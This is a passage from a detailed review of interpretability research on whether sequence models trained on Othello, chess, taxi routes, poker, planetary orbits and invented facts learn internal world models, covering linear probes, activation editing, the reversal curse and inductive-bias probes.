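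Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up chance correlations, so they looked instead for a linear map that would line up one model's activations with another's. They got similarities of 0.73 to 0.97 on random games (1 is a perfect match), and they consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It is hard to agree, because the compared models were trained on only 20,000 games and 24% to 38% of their top predictions were illegal moves. Two models' activations can also match each other without matching the true board. When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, 3% to 6% of the results were illegal, far more than the single-move error rate would suggest.

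### Chess and the skill of the players

The method had worked poorly on real Othello games, as opposed to random ones. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on about 140,000 championship games, but its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and Nanda and colleagues had little success with linear probes on it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the network had too little data. Far more chess games were available, so Karvonen trained two models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models read each game one character at a time.

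The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at roughly a 1300 rating. All 100 of its sampled games differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. Linear probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

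Karvonen then took 5,000 positions and, in each one, deleted a piece the model was about to move from its internal board by subtracting the matching probe vector from the activations. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were moves that used the missing piece. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct.

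Real games also have hidden causes that random games lack, such as the players' skill. Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a model can predict the next move better if it estimates how good the players are. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same probe scored 69.3% on an untrained network, so simple traces in the moves explain only part of the result.

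To test whether the model used this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players, did the same for 2,000 games between weak players, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Adding or subtracting this vector changed how well the larger model played:

| Score against Stockfish (%) | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
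| Normal starting position | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The random openings give a clear example of latent competence. After 20 random moves, a game looks as if bad players are playing it, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. A good predictor should then predict bad moves. Adding the skill vector recovered much of the lost playing strength without any new training, so the model had been capable of better moves than it made. In ordinary text, too, a model's performance may depend on how competent the writer of the prompt seems to be.

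### Several sets of rules in one model

Othello-GPT learned from one process, but a language model has to learn from many at once. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained networks on pairs of Othello variants. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

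Each network used one internal board across games. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as a probe trained on that second game. When the names were scrambled, the two sets of probe vectors had a similarity of only 0.03. A rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled vectors given the same treatment. The network had therefore learned nearly the same arrangement of squares from both sets of labels.

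Many lists of moves are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant where only the outermost discs flip, but the same list produces a different board in each game. The network therefore has to estimate which game it is seeing, much as the predictor in the coin example estimates which coin is in use. Chawla and colleagues found linear probes that estimated the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy from the fifth layer on. They traced the network's choice between the games to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. To test the circuit, they changed its activations on ambiguous games and measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability was 0.48 before the change, and they could raise it to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01.

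The results differed for the variant with disappearing discs. Chawla and colleagues estimate that only about 19 of the variant's 20 million training games would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves, so tracking the variant's board alongside the ordinary one would almost never have reduced the loss. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, the network mostly didn't track the variant's board. Probes recovered it with only 67% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the ordinary board.

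### Hidden cards in poker

In Othello and chess, the moves determine the position, so an ideal predictor's belief state puts all its probability on one board. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so even an ideal predictor has to remain uncertain. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands of Texas hold'em. A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a hand, such as a pair or two pairs, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80%. With the opponents' cards hidden, a nonlinear probe's estimate of a player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the estimate from simulations.

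The poker results are weaker evidence than the board-game results. The rank of a hand follows directly from cards that appear in the input, and both signals were strongest in the earliest layers, before the network had done much processing. The nonlinear probe may have computed much of this information itself instead of reading it from the activations. Kamel and colleagues did not edit the activations, so the results don't establish that the model used either quantity. The training task also differed slightly from ordinary next-token prediction, because the model had to fill in tokens removed from earlier in the hand. The simulated hands contained too few straights and flushes to test those hand types.

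### A bag of heuristics

These experiments leave open how a network computes the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that Othello-GPT uses a collection of separate rules, whereas a person would start from the opening position and update it after each move. One rule in the first two layers amounts to shifting B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct.

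The step from the board to the legal moves looked similar. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each responded almost exactly when the board contained one of a few patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons of this kind in three of the layers covered about three-quarters of them. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares can't be played in the first few moves but often can near the end. Their best guess was that the network relies entirely on independent local rules, although they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

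In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons that follow rules. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. When Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern, moves that were legal because of that pattern lost more probability than moves that were legal because of a different pattern. Away from the centre of the board, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the comparison cases. In most of the targeted cases, though, the network still gave the move a fair amount of probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues also point to work by Maar on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit the description of local rules.

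Whether these local rules contradict the world-model reading depends on how a world model is defined. Chawla and colleagues define it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. Local rules that compute a board fit that definition, because they still produce a board that the network uses. They do count against the stronger claim that the network learned the rules of Othello as one general procedure that it applies everywhere on the board.

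It is also unclear what a general procedure would look like in such a network. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time. It also can't start from the finished board for the previous move, because that board is ready only at the layer where the current one should be finished too. One commenter on Lin and colleagues' post observed that even an ordinary program for checking legal moves runs a long series of local checks. A machine that did all these checks at once could look like a mass of unrelated rules. Messy neurons are therefore fairly weak evidence against a systematic method.

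The distinction still matters for what the network can do in new situations. Local rules have to be learned pattern by pattern, which may help explain why millions of games weren't enough for Yuan and Søgaard's models. A bag of heuristics could also pass two of the earlier tests, because games that start with C5 contain mostly the same local patterns as other games, and Li and colleagues made their impossible boards by changing a single disc. Fine-tuning an Othello model on a new task would be a harder test of whether it can use the board for anything else.

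### When the model breaks the rules

Rules that are only usually right should produce some illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 complete games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. About 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move, a rate of roughly 0.2% per move. This is higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues found, partly because they checked only the model's most probable move, while sampling sometimes picks an improbable one.

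Cao and colleagues then inserted illegal moves into games of random legal moves and looked at the activations. Each illegal move either put a disc on an occupied square, trapped no discs for either player, or would have been legal only for the opponent. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, a linear probe gave the illegal move the higher score 94% of the time. Another linear probe, which also identified the broken rule, was right 78% of the time.

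Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. The shifts tended to be unusually small after an illegal move. This signal ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure rose to 75% when they first used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of a small number of features. They left editing the activations to future work, so it remains unknown whether the network uses the difference between legal and illegal moves to predict what comes next.

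## Can a model predict well and still lack a coherent picture of its world?

Othello-GPT almost always predicts a legal move, although it computes its internal board with local rules that sometimes fail. Street maps are a good test of how much such failures matter, because a map should still work after a wrong turn. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave nearly flawless directions, but the team concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map". Two years later, other researchers looked inside one of these models and found an accurate map.

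### Good directions, bad map

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each ride as a string containing the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as N, NE and E, and an end token. The string leaves out the intersections along the way, just as a list of Othello moves leaves out the board. One set of rides followed the shortest routes, a second followed the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third consisted of random walks. They trained separate models on each set, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

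The models did very well on the usual tests. Their most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

Vafa and colleagues then sampled 6,400 rides from the random-walk model and drew the map that its directions implied, using real streets wherever they could. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct rides at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those rides looked much more like Manhattan.

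They also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal turns, always leaving a possible route to the destination. When they replaced 10% of turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the shortest-route model's share of valid rides fell from 99% to 6%. All of the random-walk model's rides were still valid at that rate, but only 51% were valid when they replaced 75% of turns.

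### The compression and distinction tests

A model can score well on legal moves with almost no information about the game. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. For the same reason, a test may have to look many moves ahead to tell two positions apart.

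The compression test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a model that tracks its position should allow the same continuations after both. A model allows a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. The score is the share of route pairs for which the test finds no difference.

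The distinction test uses routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different situations, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $A(s)$ be the continuations that the model allows after route $s$. The model's recall is

$$\frac{|B\cap (A(s_1)\setminus A(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

or the share of the real differences that the model recognises. The random Connect-4 player scores zero, because it allows the same moves everywhere.

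The random-walk model scored 1.00 for recall but only 0.50 for compression. The shortest-route model scored 0.20 for recall and 0.10 for compression. Ordinary language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely, but it scored 0.21 for compression. This means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 usually judged further clues differently depending on which set it had seen.

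### An accurate map inside the taxi model

All of these tests evaluate a model by its outputs. A model could give bad directions because its map is bad, or because it loses track of its position on a good map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the random-walk model's activations to find out which was the case.

To get a direction in activation space for each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits to it and subtracted the average for all intersections. They read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time on new rides.

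Vafa and colleagues' probe had already found the taxi's position in the model. Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the model's activations and added the second's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

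The model also represents how the intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the signal for one intersection, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested. A separate signal indicates the direction of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

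### How overlapping features cause wrong turns

The model has only 1,600 activations per layer at each token, but it has to distinguish more than 4,500 intersections. It does this by superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions, so the features overlap. On average, an intersection's direction is 48° from its nearest neighbour's, while two unrelated directions would be close to 90° apart.

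Because of the overlap, a strong signal for one intersection also looks like a weaker signal for others. If the signal for the true intersection has strength $w$, an intersection at an angle $\theta$ to it appears to have a signal of strength $w\cos\theta$. The true intersection's lead is then $w(1-\cos\theta)$, or about a third of $w$ at 48°. Noise is more likely to erase this lead when $w$ is small.

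Many such mistakes do no harm, because intersections with similar directions tend to have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% had directions closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the model confuses two intersections in the same group, its next move is still legal. It can often correct its position afterwards, because it infers its position partly from its record of earlier ones.

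The taxi model groups intersections by their legal moves, but it can also tell the intersections in a group apart. Such grouping can look like a failure to distinguish states, and Vafa and other researchers were critical of it in the 2025 study that includes the orbit experiments. In a smaller version of the model, the grouping developed early in training, and the model learned to separate the intersections within each group later. That order makes sense, since the exact intersection may matter only for later tokens.

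Vafa and colleagues' map test put the model in situations that were rare in training. The destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training, and the model made an illegal move in 8.5% of rides. More than half of these errors came at least 60 moves into the ride, with at least 20 still to go. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions, and the signal for the true intersection is much weaker there. In the detour test, 25.6% of rides included an illegal move. A single forced turn did not noticeably disrupt the position signal, but repeated forced turns sent the taxi along improbable routes far from its destination, where the signal weakened in the same way.

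Beckmann and colleagues prevented some of the errors by adding the true intersection's direction to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3% in the map test, success under detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support their explanation, but more than a quarter of detour rides still failed. Confusion between overlapping intersections also accounts for only some of the illegal moves. In 29% of illegal moves in the map test and 49% in the detour test, the strongest wrong intersection barely overlapped with the true one, so the position signal had broken down more generally.

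### What remains of the first study

The reanalysis shows that Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer from the random-walk model's bad directions that it had no accurate map. Their comparison with randomly corrupted rides is also weaker than it seemed, because the model's real errors cluster in unusual situations. The compression score, too, measures something other than whether the model has located the taxi correctly. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had the correct location at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures arose in the continuations after that point. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

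The behavioural results still stand. The model gives bad directions in unfamiliar situations, despite its accurate map. The original conclusion holds up much better for the models trained on shortest routes. In the table, the first three columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training rides | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid rides with 10% worst-case detours | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection decoded |
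|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The two shortest-route models gave valid directions 96% to 99% of the time under normal conditions. They must carry some information about position, since Vafa and colleagues trained probes that recovered it with more than 90% accuracy. But teleporting worked reliably for only about one intersection in six, so these models don't seem to use a separate, stable representation of each intersection. They are the clearest case here of good prediction without a coherent map.

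The difference probably comes from the training data. Shortest routes include no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, while random walks cover all kinds of situations. But the random-walk set was also much larger, with 91 million rides compared with 2.9 million and 31 million in the other two, so variety may not be the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly.

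### Learning that left undoes right

A model can represent every street it has seen and still fail to infer what those streets imply. For example, if going right from A leads to B, then going left from B leads back to A, even if no training example includes that move. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether models make such inferences.

They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few moves that obeyed a rule. In one world, left and right undid each other. In another, the order of two moves made no difference, and in a third, one move had the same effect as two others in sequence. They left out 10% of the examples of one move, choosing only examples that a reasoner could work out from the rule and the rest of the data. They did not give any model the rule.

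Every training path had two moves, and the model had to predict the state after each. In next-state training, the model saw the state after the first move before predicting the state after the second. In compositional training, it saw only the starting state and the moves, so it had to work out the intermediate state internally. Both conditions used the same paths and the same test questions, which were all about single moves.

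Next-state training produced models that fitted the training data perfectly but got less than 1% of the missing moves right. Compositional training raised the average to 96% across the three rules and four types of network. For the left-right rule, Detkov and Thomson also tried next-state training with wider networks, larger worlds and more training steps, but none of these helped. Of the next-state models' wrong answers on missing moves, 64% were the state that a different move would have reached from the same place. The models behaved as if the two moves were the same, although nearly all the training data contradicted this.

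### Why hiding a step helps

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simple linear model that shows the same pattern. Each state $s$ has a vector $x_s$, each move $a$ has a matrix $M_a$, and the model computes its prediction from $UM_ax_s$, where $U$ is another matrix. In next-state training, the loss depends only on this product. Replacing every $M_a$ with $GM_a$ and $U$ with $UG^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, leaves every prediction unchanged. The model can therefore represent a state as a starting point completely differently from the same state as the result of a move.

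Under compositional training, the prediction after moves $a$ and $b$, $UM_bM_ax_s$, has to agree with the prediction for $b$ alone from the intermediate state $a(s)$, $UM_bx_{a(s)}$. The easiest way to achieve this is to make $M_ax_s$ close to $x_{a(s)}$. If they match exactly, moving left and then right along known paths gives $M_RM_Lx_s=x_s$. Enough such paths force $M_RM_L$ to be the identity matrix, so the rule also holds for the missing moves. The trained linear models came close to this under compositional training but not under next-state training.

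The method has limits. In the main set of worlds, neither kind of training taught a model that repeating one move four times leads back to the start. Compositional training did teach this rule when the world also had a second move that did nothing, or one that could come before or after the first with the same result. Models also did worse on longer chains of inference. In a world where the order of moves didn't matter, models trained on two-move paths got right 95% of the missing moves that followed directly from the data, 49% of those that depended on another missing move, and 15% of those one step further removed. Training on longer paths raised the last two figures considerably.

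### Does this apply to ordinary text?

Detkov and Thomson ran a similar comparison with four pretrained base models from the Gemma and Qwen families, each with up to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about roughly 500 people with changed names. One version of the text gave every link, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", while the other left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single facts.

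Models trained on text that named everyone had about 1% accuracy on missing facts. Leaving out the middle person raised accuracy to 45% for predecessors and successors, which are inverses, and to 73% for grandparents. With realistic biographical articles and models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy for grandparents was 0% when the text named everyone and 81% when it left out the middle person.

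The grandparent result is less impressive than it looks. An article in the second version might say who a woman's "mother's father" was, and the test then asked for her maternal grandfather, so the model mostly had to recognise a rewording. The other version's complete failure is more surprising, since it gave the same information in a single sentence. This is probably because the mother's name, once it appears in the text, is enough to predict the grandfather's, so the model can predict his name without connecting him to the woman herself. When Detkov and Thomson removed the paths that offered this kind of shortcut in the artificial worlds, compositional training still recovered 50% of the missing moves, down from 92%.

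Neither version taught the models to get from a parent to a child. Parents in the data had 2.5 children on average, so going from a child to a parent and back often leads to a sibling. In an artificial family tree, a 10% chance of a second child lowered accuracy from 99% to 63%. Many everyday relations have similar exceptions.

Ordinary text states some intermediate steps and leaves out others. A novel may follow a character from room to room, while a news report mentions "the minister's brother" without a name. Lists of Othello moves and taxi directions leave out every intermediate state, which may be one reason models trained on them learn to track position so well. Pretraining also repeats common facts in many wordings, whereas these experiments taught new facts in a few fixed forms and required an answer without written reasoning. So the near-zero scores suggest only that a model can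 read a fact many times without learning its consequences if the text always supplies an easier clue, not that language models fail to learn that left undoes right. It is unclear how much text with hidden steps a model needs in order to learn such consequences.

### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind involves facts that a model has learned in only one order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always began with the name and others with the description, and each appeared in 30 wordings.

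When the training facts put the description first, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the facts put the name first, it could supply the description from the name 50% of the time, but the name from the description 0% of the time. In that last test, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The training data also included other facts stated in both orders, but these did not help.

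*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact can require changing the relation as well as swapping the names, so a fair test needs the proper inverse, such as "child of" for "parent of". Berglund and colleagues used that pair to test GPT-4 on facts about real celebrities. It answered 79% of the questions asking for a celebrity's parent, but given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. Post-training might have taught GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama base models showed a similar gap. Web pages probably mention celebrities before their parents far more often than the other way round, though Berglund and colleagues couldn't check the training data.

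The models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they have the necessary skill but fail to apply it to what they learned in training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, and attribute this to the many facts that appear only rarely. Rare facts are less likely than common ones to appear in both orders.

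Later studies link the problem to how a model learns a name as a clue and as an answer. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained on next-token prediction still reversed almost no facts correctly across four sets of facts. Methods that hide words and train the model to restore them did much better, reaching 45% and 86% accuracy on facts about invented celebrities. But accuracy fell to 0% if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and linear probes revealed no consistent linear relation between them, although a nonlinear one might exist.

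Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used next-token training to get a model to answer reversed questions without including any reversed facts. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on statements about invented couples and on sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The model then named the wife correctly for about half the husbands, compared with almost none without the extra sentences. Those sentences go from Alice to her husband and back without naming him, much like the hidden steps in compositional training. Adding the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice" instead did not work.

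Ma and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts gives every possible wife the same score, while adding identity statements makes it give the right one the highest score. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. In practice, accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number but about 10% when names were three tokens long, and the models sometimes learned to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. So models can learn to reverse facts through next-token prediction, but they don't do so by default.

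### Inferring a fact that no document states

Models can sometimes draw much harder conclusions from their training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between known cities and five places identified only by numbers, such as "City 50337". One of the places was Paris, but no training document revealed this. Each place was paired only with known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included random error so that the model couldn't match them exactly to memorised figures.

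After training on about 5,000 examples per place, the model named the right city 56% of the time and could also answer questions about the country and the local food. It did this without any distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed. This makes it unlikely that the trained model was recalling a few distances and working out the answer on the spot.

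Other experiments gave similar results. A model trained only on pairs of numbers such as 19 and 6 could often write the function that connected them, such as dividing by three and rounding down. Models trained on single coin tosses learned the coin's bias. Treutlein and colleagues could tell from the probabilities a model gave whether its coin had a 70% or an 80% chance of heads for 22 of 24 models, although the models' answers were often wrong. Models also did poorly when they had to identify two functions that had no names.

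The training loss partly explains why these results seem to contradict the reversal curse. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps predict thousands of distances, so training favours weights that link the number to what the model already knows about Paris. But knowing who directed an invented film doesn't help predict any sentence that begins with the director's name. The loss doesn't explain why the models could also run their functions backwards, predicting an input from an output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how to invert simple functions in pretraining, which doesn't help with an arbitrary pair of names.

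The experiments used post-trained models and specially made datasets, so they don't establish how often this happens in pretraining, where the relevant evidence is mixed with much other text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, but the two models may differ in more than size.

Later studies found that models can also learn hidden facts about their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could report that its code was insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes this as the same kind of inference as identifying the hidden city, since both draw a common pattern from many examples. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds acted in general as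 if it were living in the 19th century. A writer from that period would have used those names, so the model had adopted a plausible hidden cause of its training data, but the data did not require it to apply that cause beyond birds.

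## Does predicting planetary orbits teach a model Newton's laws?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse. Kepler's laws predict the planets' positions accurately but don't explain why the orbits have this shape. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from gravity, a force that also accounts for falling objects and the tides. A person who knows only Kepler's laws can predict a simple orbit as well as one who knows Newton's, but can't work out the force on the planet.

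In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned Newton's laws, and concluded that it had not. Later studies found that the answer depends on how researchers encode the positions and test the model, and on how many earlier positions the model can use.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' weak pull on one another. They recorded the positions weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each spanning about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

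The model predicted orbits in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves every planet where it is. It was still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the forces on the planets of our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

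They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not include the distance at all. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

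Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this. Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and if those predictions follow no simple law, the search will probably find a different odd formula every time. The results do show, however, that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

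Missing information could explain part of the failure. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star, so it is hard to infer a planet's mass from its path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two known forces from each test system to the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The force law derived from that model's predictions was $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is still wrong.

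### The same test on large language models

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet in each of five simulated systems, along with the size of the force at ten of those positions. The prompt described the planet and its sun but called the forces only "outcomes". The models had to fill in the missing outcomes, and most of their answers were poor.

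The task in the sample prompt is easy for someone who thinks of gravity. At position (−26.06, −7.01), the outcome is 0.00002908. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.0212. Another labelled point gives the same product, so each missing outcome is 0.0212 divided by the squared distance. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training text of all three models, but they either did not connect it to a list of unnamed numbers or did not apply it consistently. The test was small, and much stronger models have appeared since.

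### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It fine-tunes a model on many small datasets and checks what kind of rule the model tends to learn, whereas the probes in earlier sections read a model's activations.

In the Othello version, the researchers randomly label each board 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on 100 sequences of moves, each labelled according to the board it leads to, and then have the model predict labels for other sequences. They repeat this 100 times with new labels. Two sequences that lead to the same board have the same label, so a model that generalises from boards should give them the same prediction. The probe tests for this rather than for accuracy, because the labels are random and those of unseen boards can't be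 predicted.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and let $m_D(x)$ be the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The probe has two scores:

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the model treats sequences that lead to the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. Both are needed because a model that predicts 0 for everything would get a perfect R-IB score without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

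The solar-system version uses labels that vary with the planets' masses, positions and velocities. It compares the orbit model with a model that receives those quantities directly. The orbit model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on Othello and on a "lattice", a line of five positions along which a walker steps left or right or stays put. The table gives the results for the transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The untrained networks started fine-tuning from random weights.

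| | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the lattice, pretraining clearly helped the LSTM, while the transformer improved on one score and got worse on the other. All the networks did well when the lattice had only two or three positions and did worse as it got longer. On Othello, pretraining did not help the transformer. It left R-IB unchanged and lowered D-IB, although the pretrained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

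The choice of test sequences may have helped the untrained transformer. They all came from 210 openings that used the same ten moves in different orders. A network that encodes only which squares are full can distinguish many of those positions.

Pretraining was much more useful on ordinary tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to judge whether a board had more black or white discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Pretraining also raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a question about the edges. The probe had scored the pretrained transformer no higher than the untrained one, so a low score on it doesn't mean that pretraining will be useless for a new task.

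### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

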